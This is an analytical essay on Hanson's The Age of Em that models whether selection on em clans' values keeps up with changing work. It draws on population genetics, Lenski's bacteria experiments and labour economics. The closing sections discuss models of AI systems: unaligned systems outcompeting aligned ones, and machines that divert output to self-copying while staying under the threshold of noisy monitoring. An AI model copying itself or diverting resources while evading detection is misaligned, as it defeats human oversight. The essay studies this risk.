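Reviewers of *The Age of Em* have said more about the era's length than about its equilibrium reasoning. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg finds the economic arguments "fairly robust" whether the copyable workers are ems or AIs. But he warns that the em age may soon turn into something far more radical, and that nobody yet has good tools for analysing such scenarios. He also suggests looking for the smallest changes in Hanson's assumptions that would transform the outcome, such as whatever would make change slow.

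In his *Book review* on his site Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey presses Hanson on how close wages would come to subsistence, since living on 1% more than subsistence is very different from living on 50% more. A reply on the page, apparently from Hanson, guesses that 10% would be typical. McCluskey's doubts about the book's assumptions matter more for selection. He is least sure that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch, and that they would long remain too opaque for anyone to redesign them drastically. If either assumption fails early, new kinds of mind arrive while selection is still acting on the old ones. Neither reviewer argues that selection would fail to catch up.

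### Poor workers who copy quickly

The most serious reply to this case is that people are out of equilibrium for reasons that would not apply to ems. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would keep people poor, and Bostrom thinks this has not happened because people reproduce slowly and want few children. Ems can be copied quickly, and a few people as willing to be copied as Hanson's contract lawyer are enough to make up for most people wanting few descendants. Hanson's dreamtime also depends on a society being wealthy enough to survive mistakes that would ruin a poorer one, and a clan that earns barely more than its running costs does not have that wealth.

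Bostrom's 2009 essay puts world economic growth at about 3% a year over the preceding three decades and population growth at just over 1%. At those rates the economy doubles in about 23 years, while the population grows by only about a quarter. Work can change a great deal in that time, while selection has few births to act on.

In Hanson's em economy, growth comes mostly from making more ems, so output can hardly double unless their number roughly doubles too. Each doubling therefore adds about as many new copies as there were ems before, and somebody has to choose a template for each one. Firms that use short-lived copies would choose templates far more often. Hanson also expects innovation to contribute less to em growth than it does to growth now, so each doubling might change the work less than a doubling does today.

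This greatly weakens the argument from the present. Low fertility among rich people who take decades to raise a child is weak evidence about poor ems who can start work moments after someone copies them. The reply has less force against the parts of the case that don't rely on wealth or slow reproduction. Human owners could still forbid separate em cultures, and a custom that every clan shared would still face no competitor. A cheaper way of checking deals would still shift the equilibrium, however poor the clans were. Fast copying would let them reach the new equilibrium sooner, but whether they did so before the next invention would depend on how many rounds of selection happened in between.

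## Whether tasks change faster than selection can respond

Suppose new accounting software arrives every ten years, and a bookkeeping firm can run five selection rounds in that time. If everything ran a thousand times faster, the software would arrive every few days, but the firm would still run five rounds between versions, so its bookkeepers would suit the software no better or worse than before. Whether selection keeps up therefore depends on how far the work changes during one selection round, rather than on the calendar speed of an em economy. That change depends on how much the work changes per subjective year and how many subjective years a round takes.

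### Growth on the ems' clock

Hanson does not directly estimate how fast em jobs would change, but in *The Age of Em* he expects the economy to double about once a month, with more of the growth coming from a rising number of ems than from innovation. A typical em would find this world more stable than people find theirs now, and would need little retraining in a career that lasted a subjective century. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that ems would usually run fast enough to fit a whole career inside one doubling of the economy, so their training would still be useful at the end. At 1,000 times human speed, a month is only 82 subjective years, so a full century would require about 1,200 times human speed.

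The economy's growth rate per subjective year, which can be compared with today's growth rate, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of subjective years the economy takes to double.

| Economy doubles every | Worker's speed | Subjective years per doubling | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years (now) | human | 15 | 4.6% |
| month | 1,000 times human | 82 | 0.8% |
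| week | 1,000 times human | 19 | 3.6% |
| month | 100 times human | 8.2 | 8% |

On Hanson's main figures, an em would see less than a fifth as much economic growth in a subjective year as a person sees in a year now. But this result depends heavily on how fast the economy doubles and how fast ems run. If the economy doubled weekly and em speed stayed the same, most of the difference would disappear. If it doubled monthly, an em running at about 180 times human speed would see as much growth per subjective year as people do now, and slower ems would see more.

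The weekly figure has weaker support than the monthly one. Econlib (2008) quotes an article in which Hanson says a new era might speed up growth by 60 to 250 times, so that the economy would double in a week to a month. But even the larger factor would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about three weeks, not one.

Clans can also partly choose how fast their ems run. An hour of an em's thought costs about the same at any speed in Hanson's range, so a clan whose trade changes quickly could run its workers faster, and they would finish their careers before their training became outdated. Physical work limits this option. Hanson expects faster ems to have smaller robot bodies, and a body that feels natural at 1,000 times human speed is two millimetres tall. An em that handles full-sized pipes probably has to run at close to human speed. At that speed, an economy that doubles every month grows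 about 4,000-fold in each year the em experiences. Hanson's claim of stability is about the typical em, who has an office job.

### Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls the forecast of such rapid growth the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. Hanson's engineering argument for it starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took as long to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take about five weeks. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow real growth. He argues that zoning rules could be enough to slow it, and that even the friendliest governments impose plenty of other rules. He adds that natural resources and good locations are scarce, and that if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it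 at human speed.

Hanson's other argument extrapolates from past growth eras, and Caplan gives it almost no weight against the rule that nearly all fantastic claims are false. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a follow-up on Econlib, he says that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI. Elias Hakansson, a reader, replies there that an em needs only hardware, electricity and connected real estate, and that ems would also conduct their politics and organisation at high speed. Another reader, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks what piece of infrastructure no technology could ever double in a year.

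Neither side offers much evidence. A printer that makes half its own parts is weak evidence of how fast an economy could build the chip factories and power stations that an em city would need in large numbers. Caplan lists bottlenecks without estimating how long any would last.

If Caplan is right, though, ems would find their world even more stable than Hanson says. At Caplan's upper limit of twice today's growth rate, an em economy would double every seven and a half years. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would see one doubling in 7,500 subjective years, or growth of less than 0.01% per subjective year. A shortage of new machines would not stop selection either, because employers could still replace the copies on existing machines, as they did with templates A and B. Slow growth would help the case against equilibrium only if ems also ran slowly. At human speed, they would see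 growth of about 9% per subjective year, twice what people see now.

### Why growth is a poor measure of changing work

All of these figures describe output, which can grow without anybody's job changing. Hanson told an Econlib reader that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. An em city that builds an identical second city and fills it with copies has doubled its output, but each copy does the same job as its original. Hanson makes a rough allowance for this in his Overcoming Bias post. If half of em growth came from making more ems, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation that now goes with one doubling. The 0.8% a year would then include only about 0.4% a year from innovation.

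Growth can also understate how much work changes. If bookkeepers make up 1% of workers and a new program does their job for free, their trade disappears, but total output rises by only about 1% once they find other work. Growth of 0.8% per subjective year is therefore compatible with a trade of that size disappearing about every fourteen months. Work can also change without any growth, as when cheats and the people who check for them keep adapting to each other.

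Innovation could go slower or faster than expected. Hanson doubts that a huge supply of em researchers would speed it up in proportion. He says most innovation does not come from formal research, and measured research progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many would make only twice the progress. But his post also assumes that ordinary AI, at past rates of progress, would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. A reader comments that the post has aged badly, and AI progress since then supports that view. Every task that ordinary software takes over changes the work left for ems, however slowly their economy grows.

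A growth rate of 0.8% is therefore compatible with jobs that hardly change in a subjective century and with jobs that disappear every few years.

### A target that keeps moving

Population geneticists model how fast selection responds by considering a population whose best possible trait value, the target, moves a little further away in every generation. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) sets out the derivation.

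Take appetite for risk as the trait again, and let the best appetite for the work rise by *k* in each selection round. Write *G* for the lag between the average template and the target, and let selection close a fraction *s* of it in each round. The lag in the next round is then

G′ = (1 − s)G + k

The lag stops changing when selection closes exactly as much of it as the work adds, which is when sG = k, or

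G = k/s

If s = 0.05 and k = 0.1, the lag settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations of the trait. A population that starts on target has a lag of 0.1 after one round, 0.8 after ten and 1.85 after fifty. At a lag of 2, if the trait follows a bell curve, only about one template in 44 has at least the appetite for risk that the work rewards most.

In the model, the fraction *s* equals V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the inherited trait and W measures how much the work tolerates templates that miss the target. With V = 1, an *s* of 0.05 means that W is 19. If all templates are alike, V is zero, so *s* is zero and selection has no effect.

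Lag has a cost, because the average copy does its job less well than a copy on target would. The model multiplies the population's growth in each round by

exp(−G² / 2(V + W))

which is about 0.90 for a lag of 2. The population makes nearly 10% fewer copies per round than it would with no lag. The exponent contains the square of the lag, so the cost rises steeply. If the target moves twice as fast, the lag doubles to 4 and the loss is 33%.

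At some speed the loss becomes too large for the population to replace itself. Suppose a population centred on the target would multiply by R in each round. Setting R times the factor above equal to 1 gives the critical speed:

k_c = s√(2(V + W) ln R)

If a clan on target could double its numbers each round, k_c is about 0.26. If it could grow by only 10%, k_c is just under 0.1, and the clan in the example eventually dwindles. Poverty therefore makes a clan more vulnerable to change. If typical em pay is only about 10% above subsistence, as Hanson has apparently guessed, a clan that spent its whole surplus on new copies would be very close to this limit.

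If the target moves by 0.3 per round, the clan that could double in each round cannot survive. Its numbers would still grow for about 40 rounds, because the lag takes that long to build up, and then they would fall. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains why such a population does not recover. The target keeps moving, and all members do badly, including the best adapted. As numbers fall, the population also loses some of the variety that selection needs.

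### How fast populations have kept up

Kopp and Matuszewski think that natural populations can rarely sustain much more than 0.1 standard deviations of inherited change per generation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025), a newer and larger test, concludes that typical wild species can sustain at most 0.02 to 0.04. Pagel and colleagues simulated 119,984 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species, and shifted the trait value that selection favored in each one at a steady rate. The median population died out after 141 generations. Only 5.1% survived all 240,000 generations, and the median survivor changed by 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

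Breeders have done much better. Pagel and colleagues cite experiments that raised the number of bristles on fruit flies by 13 to 19 standard deviations in 75 to 90 generations, or about 0.2 per generation. Such rapid change is possible because these programmes typically discard 80% to 95% of each generation and then restore the population to its original size. An em firm could do the same in a deliberate selection round like the one Shulman describes, so the breeders' figure is probably the better guide to what firms could achieve per round, at least at first.

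Ems may not keep responding to selection as flies do. Flies reproduce sexually, which shuffles their genes into new combinations each generation and keeps giving breeders variety to select from. Two ems cannot merge, so they reproduce more like bacteria. Bürger and Krall report that when the traits selection favors keep changing, a large sexual population gains inherited variety and so responds faster, but that populations without sex mostly don't get this benefit.

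*Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change* (Lynch, Gabriel and Wood, 1991) gives the closest biological model to a clan, a population of microorganisms that reproduce by cloning. A culture that starts from a single clone hardly responds to selection until mutation supplies differences to select. In the long run, the population's lag behind its changing environment is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which new variety appears, so halving the lag requires quadrupling that rate.

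For a clan, new variety comes from training. A firm that trains all its risk analysts the same way has an *s* near zero, no matter how many copies it runs or how often it compares them. If it gives each trainee different teachers and first jobs, it has differences to select from, but it pays for many trainees who turn out worse. This fits well with Hanson's expectation that firms will want varied trainees and uniform workers.

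The critical speed applies less easily to ems. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that selection depends on how well members of a population do relative to one another, while the population's survival depends on how well they do in absolute terms. A fish population that adapts too slowly to a warming sea dies out. But if every clan of bookkeepers falls behind the latest software, clients still need bookkeeping, so its price rises and the clans stay in work. They disappear only if something or someone else, such as a program or the copies of a newly scanned person, can do the job more cheaply. For ems, the critical speed is better understood as the rate of change at which a clan loses its trade to an outsider.

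Learning also reduces the lag. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, plasticity, which is an organism's adjustment to its surroundings within its lifetime, has the same effect as slowing the target down. If retraining lets each copy make up half of every change in its work, the inherited trait has to follow only the other half. The lag in the example then falls from 2 to 1, and the resulting loss falls from nearly 10% to 2.5%. But copies that start from an old file still have to learn the adjustment again, and Hanson expects ems to become less flexible as their subjective age increases.

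### One year or a whole career

How much tasks change during a round of selection depends on how long the round lasts. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a year in just under nine hours of calendar time, and a century-long career in 36 or 37 days. If the economy doubles every month, it grows by 0.8% during those nine hours and more than doubles during the career.

Suppose the target moves by a thousandth of a standard deviation per subjective year. If firms compare templates only after every copy finishes a century-long career, *k* is 0.1 and the lag is 2, as before. If they compare templates every subjective year and still close 5% of the lag each time, *k* is 0.001, the lag is 0.02, and the resulting loss is about a thousandth of one percent. Long careers make life stable for the individual em, but they could slow selection a great deal if firms waited for them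 to end.

A firm probably learns less from a one-year trial than from a whole career, so each trial would close a smaller fraction of the lag. Yearly rounds would still do better than career-long ones unless each closed only a hundredth as much of the lag, 0.05% instead of 5%. A year of ledgers is surely enough to judge a bookkeeper's speed and accuracy, but it might not reveal whether a template grows bored or careless after sixty years in the job. Firms would select slowly for traits that take a career to show, even if they selected quickly for everything else.

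Running trials faster than work could avoid much of the wait. At a million times human speed, the top of Hanson's range, a century-long trial takes about 53 minutes and costs no more than any other century of an em's time. Testing 1,000 templates this way costs as much as 1,000 careers, or 0.1% of the bill for a trade that will employ a million copies for a career each. For a trade with only fifty copies, such as Maltese shipping law, the same test costs twenty times the whole bill.

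Fast trials work only if the firm can also speed up everything the em deals with. Simulated colleagues and clients may be good enough for bookkeeping. But suppose an em manages a building project that takes two weeks. Its employer has to wait 38 subjective years to see how the building turns out, and the economy grows by nearly 40% in the meantime. If the bottlenecks on Caplan's list made such projects take years, the employer would wait longer for each result, but the economy would presumably also grow more slowly, so the change per round of selection might be much the same.

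Selection would therefore keep up with changing tasks most easily in large trades whose work firms can simulate, and least easily in small trades and in work that has to wait for physical processes.

### When new workers are copies

The genetic models leave out how workers move between jobs when technology changes, which economists have studied directly. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compare two episodes in the United States: the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900, and the spread of information and communications technology after 1980. Using census data on men aged 16 to 64, they measured how exposed each occupation was to the new technology and tracked employment in that occupation over the next four decades.

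The labour market adjusted quickly to the first change. By 1920, employment had risen strongly in the occupations that manufacturing used most, and manufacturing wages had risen little relative to other wages. After 1980, relative wages in the most exposed occupations rose within a decade, but relative employment did not start to rise until after 2000. Over the whole period, relative employment rose only about half as much as in the earlier episode. The rise in pay shows that demand had increased, but workers were slow to move into these occupations.

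Young workers account for the difference. The employment response among men under 30 was 21% larger than among older men after 1900 and 124% larger after 1980, when older workers hardly moved into the exposed occupations. Adão and colleagues trace this to skill specificity. They scored occupations on manual, routine and cognitive tasks and found that the jobs that expanded after 1980 were much less like the rest of the economy's jobs than those that expanded after 1900. A farmhand could become a machine operator more easily than a machine operator could become a systems analyst, so the later adjustment had to wait for a new generation to train.

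Another possible explanation is that it was easier to change jobs in 1900, but Adão and colleagues think most obstacles, such as the cost of moving from the countryside to a city, were greater then. Computers could also have favoured the young, but in German data older and younger workers with similar exposure reported using computers and the internet about equally. One weakness of the study is that it had no good data on what jobs involved in 1900, so Adão and colleagues had to assume that the ranking of occupations by task was much the same as in later decades.

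The comparison is also further evidence that growth is a poor measure of how much work is changing. Computers required a larger change in skills than electricity did, yet Adão and colleagues cite earlier research which found weaker productivity gains after computers arrived.

Ems could complete the slow part of this process quickly. The United States had to wait about 40 years for children to grow up, choose a subject and replace their elders. An economy doubles more than twice in that time at Hanson's figure of 15 years per doubling. An em firm can instead train one new template and make as many copies as it has machines for. If the training takes ten subjective years, it is over in less than four days, or about an eighth of a monthly doubling. The copies already in the job don't need to learn the new skills, since the firm can end them or retire them to a slower speed. A technology that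 needs very unfamiliar skills might therefore cause only a short delay among ems, though it would cause a long one among people.

New technologies often spread only as fast as people learn to use them. Copying trained emulations removes that limit, so firms would adopt each invention sooner, and the work of everyone who deals with those firms would change sooner too. Faster adaptation in one trade can therefore change the tasks to which other trades must adapt.

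Human newcomers to a trade differ from the people they replace. A firm using emulations, however, can load a flexible young version of its best worker from storage and train it for a new job. The new copies have different skills but the same original temperament, so the firm adapts to the new technology without any selection among inherited traits. The effect on values depends on whether the old temperament is an advantage in the new work.

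Such retraining is cheap per copy only in large occupations, because in a small one the cost is spread over few copies. For example, a firm might reasonably keep its existing specialists in Maltese shipping law until the law had changed a good deal.

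## Whether a moving environment weakens selection on values

Selection on values can continue in an em economy even if new software keeps every bookkeeper's skills permanently behind the work. Suppose half the copies of a bookkeeper named Mira like evenings with friends and half don't, and a new program leaves all of them 30% slower than a perfectly trained worker. The unsociable copies still close 5% more ledgers than the sociable ones. Because the lag slows both groups equally, it doesn't affect an employer's comparison between them.

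Changing tasks protect a value only if they change the gap between copies that hold it and copies that don't. The amount of protection depends on how often that gap reverses and how much of it remains after the changes offset each other.

### Counting in log-odds

Selection against a value is easier to track in log-odds than in percentages. In one round, a 5% disadvantage takes more than a percentage point off a value held by half of the population, but only about a twentieth of a point off one held by 99%. If p is the share that holds the value, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a constant disadvantage multiplies them by the same factor every round. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore fall by the same amount every round. A share of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of −4.6.

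Biologists who compete strains of microbes against each other face the same choice of scale. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recommend log-odds for most cases, because a winning strain's share usually follows an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line on this scale. Many laboratories use the plain logarithm of the share, which overestimates the change once a strain is common.

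A value whose log-odds fall by 0.05 per round, which is close to a 5% disadvantage in copying, goes from 99% of the population to 1% in 9.19/0.05, or about 184 rounds. Its share is still 90% after the first 48 rounds, so an observer could easily mistake the early decline for noise.

### A steady cost under changing tasks

Now suppose the tasks change. The value's effect then has a steady component, which keeps its sign whatever the work is, and a fluctuating component, which changes sign. Suppose the steady component is a disadvantage c of 1% per round and the fluctuating component is σ = 10%, up or down at random. The value is then an 11% disadvantage in a bad round and a 9% advantage in a good one. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured such effects in ems.

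After n rounds the steady component has lowered the log-odds by cn. The fluctuating component has added n random steps of size σ. Each step has variance σ², and the variances of independent steps add up, so the total has a typical size of σ√n. The two are equal when

cn = σ√n, or n = (σ/c)²

which here is (10/1)² = 100 rounds. After that the steady cost outgrows the noise.

| Rounds | Fall from the steady cost | Typical size of the noise | Chance that the value has gained ground |
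|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 9 | 3 | 0.1% |

(The last column uses the bell curve, which is a rough guide at 25 rounds and a good one later.)

In the median history, the value's share falls from 99% to 1% in about 919 rounds. If the work had stayed in its bad state, where the value carries a disadvantage of 11% every round, the same fall would have taken 84 rounds, so change delays the loss about elevenfold but doesn't prevent it. Over the first 25 rounds, however, the value spreads in nearly a third of possible histories, and an economist who watched only that long might well decide that change was protecting it.

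Tasks rarely change every round. If each kind of work lasts m rounds, then n rounds contain n/m independent regimes, each of which moves the log-odds by σm. The noise then has a typical size of σm√(n/m) = σ√(mn), and the steady cost overtakes it after m(σ/c)² rounds, or 100m with our numbers. Rapid change therefore protects values less than slow change does, because m is small and the good and bad rounds cancel sooner. If each regime lasts 20 rounds, the steady cost overtakes the noise after 2,000 rounds, compared with 100 if the work changes every round.

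A long regime can eliminate a value. In the example, 50 rounds of unfavorable work reduce the value's share of the population from half to about 0.4%, which is less than one copy in a clan of 200. Ems could reload the lost template from storage, but somebody would need a reason to do it.

A moving environment does protect two kinds of value. The first has a very small steady disadvantage. If c is 0.01% instead of 1%, the crossover takes a million rounds, and for practical purposes selection has no direction. The second has an effect that truly reverses, with no steady component. Its share is as likely to rise as to fall, but its log-odds wander further and further over time. After 10,000 rounds from an even start, there is only about a 35% chance that its share lies between 1% and 99%.

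How much this matters for ems depends on how many rounds of selection the era contains. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two, and in two calendar years an em running at 1,000 times human speed lives 2,000 subjective years. If firms compare templates every subjective year, a steady disadvantage of about 0.5% per round is enough to cut a value's share from 99% to 1% before the era ends. If they compare templates only after century-long careers, there are 20 rounds, and even a 5% disadvantage per round lowers the share only to 97%. Long rounds could therefore protect old values far more than changing tasks do.

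### The growth rate that wins

When conditions vary, the template with the highest long-run growth rate spreads. Because growth compounds, this is not always the template with the highest average result. Suppose a bold template makes 1.5 copies of itself for each existing copy in a boom and 0.6 in a slump, while a cautious one always makes 1. The bold template averages 1.05, but a boom followed by a slump leaves it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its original number. Its geometric mean fitness, the constant growth rate per round that would give the same result, is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. After ten booms and ten slumps, it has about 35% of its original number.

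*Adaptation to extreme stress under the growth-survival fitness trade-off* (2025) applies the same idea to microbes such as yeast, which alternate between growth and stress. In its model, the type with the highest growth rate over the whole cycle dominates in the long run. Neither growth rate during the growth phase nor survival under stress is enough to identify that type.

A value whose effect on copying fluctuates can lose ground even if its average effect is zero, because long-run growth depends on the geometric mean. For example, if a value raises copying by 10% in one round and cuts it by 10% in the next, the combined effect is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, a loss of about 0.5% per round against a rival whose numbers hold steady. At that rate, its share would fall from 99% to 1% in about 1,830 rounds. The gain and loss cancel only if they match as ratios, as 1.10 and 1/1.10 do.

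A clan can avoid this penalty if its copies don't all face the slump at the same time. If the bold clan works in two trades with opposite cycles and divides its copies equally between them at the start of each round, it grows by a factor of 1.05 every round and outgrows the cautious template. Variable work therefore selects against a risky value much more strongly in a clan with one trade than in a clan with many.

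### Whether selection finishes when nothing changes

The comparison so far has assumed that selection would reach equilibrium in an unchanging environment. The best-known test of that assumption is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all founded from one ancestral strain. Every day someone moves a hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask with a small ration of glucose, and the bacteria grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which stay alive, so they can later thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. An em firm could similarly run an old template beside a new one. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate in that flask divided by the ancestor's.

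In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. A hyperbola has a ceiling, which in their best fit is 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. A power law has none:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The power law fitted much better. When they fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law predicted the later gains accurately and the hyperbola predicted too little.

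Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the curve against more than 1,100 new competitions that had not been used to fit it. They used nine of the populations, because the other three no longer suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. All nine populations improved, so selection was still raising fitness after 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment.

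The reason the gains slow down is less clear. Wiser and colleagues derive the power law by assuming that helpful mutations help bacteria less when they are already fit, and that lineages with different helpful mutations compete. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that the slowdown alone does little to distinguish between rival explanations, including some in which mutations don't interact at all.

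Fink and Manhart later reanalysed the competition data and found the same long-term rise in fitness whether they measured it per generation or per daily cycle, though the two measures ranked the 12 populations differently at almost every time point. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* finds that the genetic changes fit a theory in which, after an early period of adjustment, several functions of the cell keep improving together at the same rate.

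A population can be out of equilibrium without being far from it. On the fitted curve, fitness rose 37% in the first 5,000 generations and only 0.8% in the 5,000 before generation 60,000. The bacteria never reached selection equilibrium, but they became much fitter than their ancestors. If a flask starts with 99% ancestors and 1% descendants with the curve's generation-60,000 fitness of 1.72, the descendants make up more than 99% of it after four daily transfers. A clan that never stops improving could likewise lose almost all of the temperament it started with.

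Competition between lineages is also a plausible source of the fluctuating component. Like bacteria, ems can't combine two lineages' discoveries. If the best new skill appears in a sociable template, firms will copy the sociability along with the skill, even if sociability is a 1% disadvantage. The next breakthrough may come in an unsociable template, so innovation pushes linked values up and down at random, as in the illustration above. A firm can weaken the link by training both templates in the new skill, which ordinary retraining would do whenever the skill can be taught.

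*The stagnation paradox* points out that a newer strain with higher relative fitness would not necessarily grow faster than its ancestor if each had its own flask. In the experiment, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately. Among clans, each new template could likewise outcompete the last without making the economy as a whole better off.

### Adaptation that never arrives

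*Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution* (2010), by Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig, defines a measure of biological adaptation, called fitness flux, that doesn't assume an equilibrium. It multiplies each change in a variant's share by the variant's advantage at that moment, then adds up the results over time. The total stops growing on average at equilibrium, but it keeps rising in a changing environment because the population keeps adapting to new conditions.

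Suppose half of a clan is sociable, and sociability gives a 10% advantage in this round's work. The sociable share rises to about 52.5%, and the flux, which is the change in share times the advantage, is 0.025 × 0.10, or 0.0025. In the next round the work changes and sociability becomes a 10% disadvantage. The share falls back to half, and because both the change and the advantage are negative, the flux is again 0.0025. The flux therefore measures adaptation in both rounds, even though the sociable share ends where it started.

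For a variant held by half the population, the flux per round is about a quarter of its squared advantage. With a steady disadvantage of 1% and swings of 10%, the average squared advantage is 0.01² + 0.10², so the steady disadvantage supplies only about 1% of the total. Such an economy would show intense adaptation however long we measured it, but nearly all of it would go back and forth as the tasks changed, and only the remaining 1% would remove the value. A high flux is therefore good evidence that the economy has not settled, but almost no evidence that its values are safe.

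### Cycles and conventions

Fluctuations can also arise within the population itself. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) models "lineages" of AI systems that choose how many copies of themselves to run, and much of the mathematics would apply to clans. In one example, a game of Rock-Scissors-Paper with equal wins and losses, the three strategies' shares of the population circle around a third each without converging, and average earnings never rise.

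A cycle protects only the dispositions that take part in it. Suppose the clans that trust, check or cheat each come in two versions, a sociable one that makes 1% fewer copies because it spends time with friends, and an unsociable one. Each round, the sociable version of each kind falls 1% behind the unsociable version, whichever kind is ahead. After about 919 rounds, the sociable versions have dropped from 99% to 1% of each kind, while the cycle continues. Vallier proves the general result by showing that the logarithm of a type's share, relative to the mixture of types that always does better, falls without limit even if the rivals' shares never settle.

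Lenski's bacteria show no sign of such circles. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population, in which fitness was transitive. If B beat A and C beat B, then C beat A by about the expected margin. But these strains lived on one sugar in a shaken flask, and clans that live by dealing with one another have many more ways to form such circles.

A population can also have several equilibria. In *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that long evolution will produce descendants who directly value having more descendants. In a note added the same day, he allows that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in one of them maximising reproduction might also happen to serve other values we care about. He doubts that anyone could maintain the necessary conditions for long, and adds that the equilibrium could drift towards other values.

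Suppose ems work in pairs. Sociable pairs earn $10 an hour each, silent pairs earn $11, and mixed pairs can't work together, so they earn nothing. If partners meet at random, sociable ems do better whenever they make up more than 11/21, or 52%, of the population. Above that threshold sociability spreads to everyone, and below it silence does. Vallier analyzes a game of this form and also finds two stable conventions, separated by an unstable mixture. A sociable economy could therefore last indefinitely, although a silent one would produce 10% more.

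Such an equilibrium lasts only if outsiders have to deal with incumbents, and ems can avoid that. A small silent clan that does more than 10/11 of its business with its own copies earns more than $10 an hour and can grow from almost nothing. Technological change can also end the equilibrium. If a new tool raises what silent pairs earn to $40, the sociable share needed to sustain the sociable convention rises from 52% to 80%, and a population that is 70% sociable would fall short. Going back to the old tool would not restore the convention if the sociable share had fallen below 52% in the meantime.

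Hanson thinks the only way to escape selection on values is to stop the changes that cause it, or slow them drastically, which would again require a world government. He thinks a civilisation that stopped changing in a changing universe would risk rot.

### Two economic models of copying machines

Vallier's theory contains results on both sides of the argument, depending on the assumptions. In his model, if lineages compete for a fixed total of resources, better performers always grow faster, and the feedback from shifting shares to earnings is weaker than selection, then average performance rises until the surviving types are equally good. If the equilibrium then drifts slowly, the population lags behind it by a distance proportional to the speed of the drift divided by the speed of selection, the same form as the lag formula k/s. This result also requires a single attracting equilibrium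 for each state of the technology, so it does not cover conventions with two resting points.

He also assumes that innovation is rare enough that each new type takes over or dies out before the next arrives. People who think an em economy would never reach equilibrium reject this assumption, so his proof of convergence doesn't refute them.

Vallier's theorem about values compares "aligned" AI systems, whose behaviour serves human purposes, with unaligned ones, and assumes that the aligned systems earn less whenever the two compete. The log-odds of the aligned type then fall every round by the difference in earnings. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the aligned type could earn more in nearly half of all rounds and still disappear if it earned less on average. Whether it does earn less on average is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address, and Vallier thinks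 institutions could make aligned behaviour profitable.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a more specific model. Each machine in the model spends the first h units of its output on copies of itself and the rest on goods for people. The efficient machine has h = 1, just enough to replace itself. Small copying errors produce machines with a slightly higher h. Firms can't rewrite the software and decide only how much electricity each machine gets. Technology and the total supply of electricity never change.

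If buyers can see exactly how a machine behaves, the efficient economy can be stable. Machines that copy themselves too much sell for less, so firms give them less power, and they die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made, Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is unstable, however precise the signal. The only stable equilibrium is then one where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

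The proof relies on very small deviations. Suppose errors in the signal follow a triangular distribution from −10% to +10%, peaking at zero. A machine that makes 1% too many copies produces a signal outside the normal range only 0.5% of the time. Even if firms scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it multiplies by about 1.005 per round (1.01 × 0.995). At that rate, it would take about 1,860 rounds to grow from 1% to 99% of the population.

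Two features of this example limit how well the theorem applies to ems. The first is speed. If the signal's error is at most 1%, the most successful deviant gains only about 0.005% per round and needs roughly 184,000 rounds, far more than an em era would contain. The second is the shape of the noise, since the proof requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, the same deviant would be detected 5% of the time, and scrapping would be enough to stop it. With ems, unlike these machines, a firm can also go back to a trusted old file, which undoes copying errors altogether.

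Ely and Szentes keep technology fixed, but the example suggests that changing tasks would speed up the spread of a disposition to divert output to self-copying. When the work changes every few months, a firm finds it harder to tell whether a clan did badly because of this diversion or because the task was new. In the triangular case, the best deviant's advantage is about half the square of the largest possible error, so doubling that error makes the takeover four times as fast.

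## How long earnings above subsistence last in a changing economy

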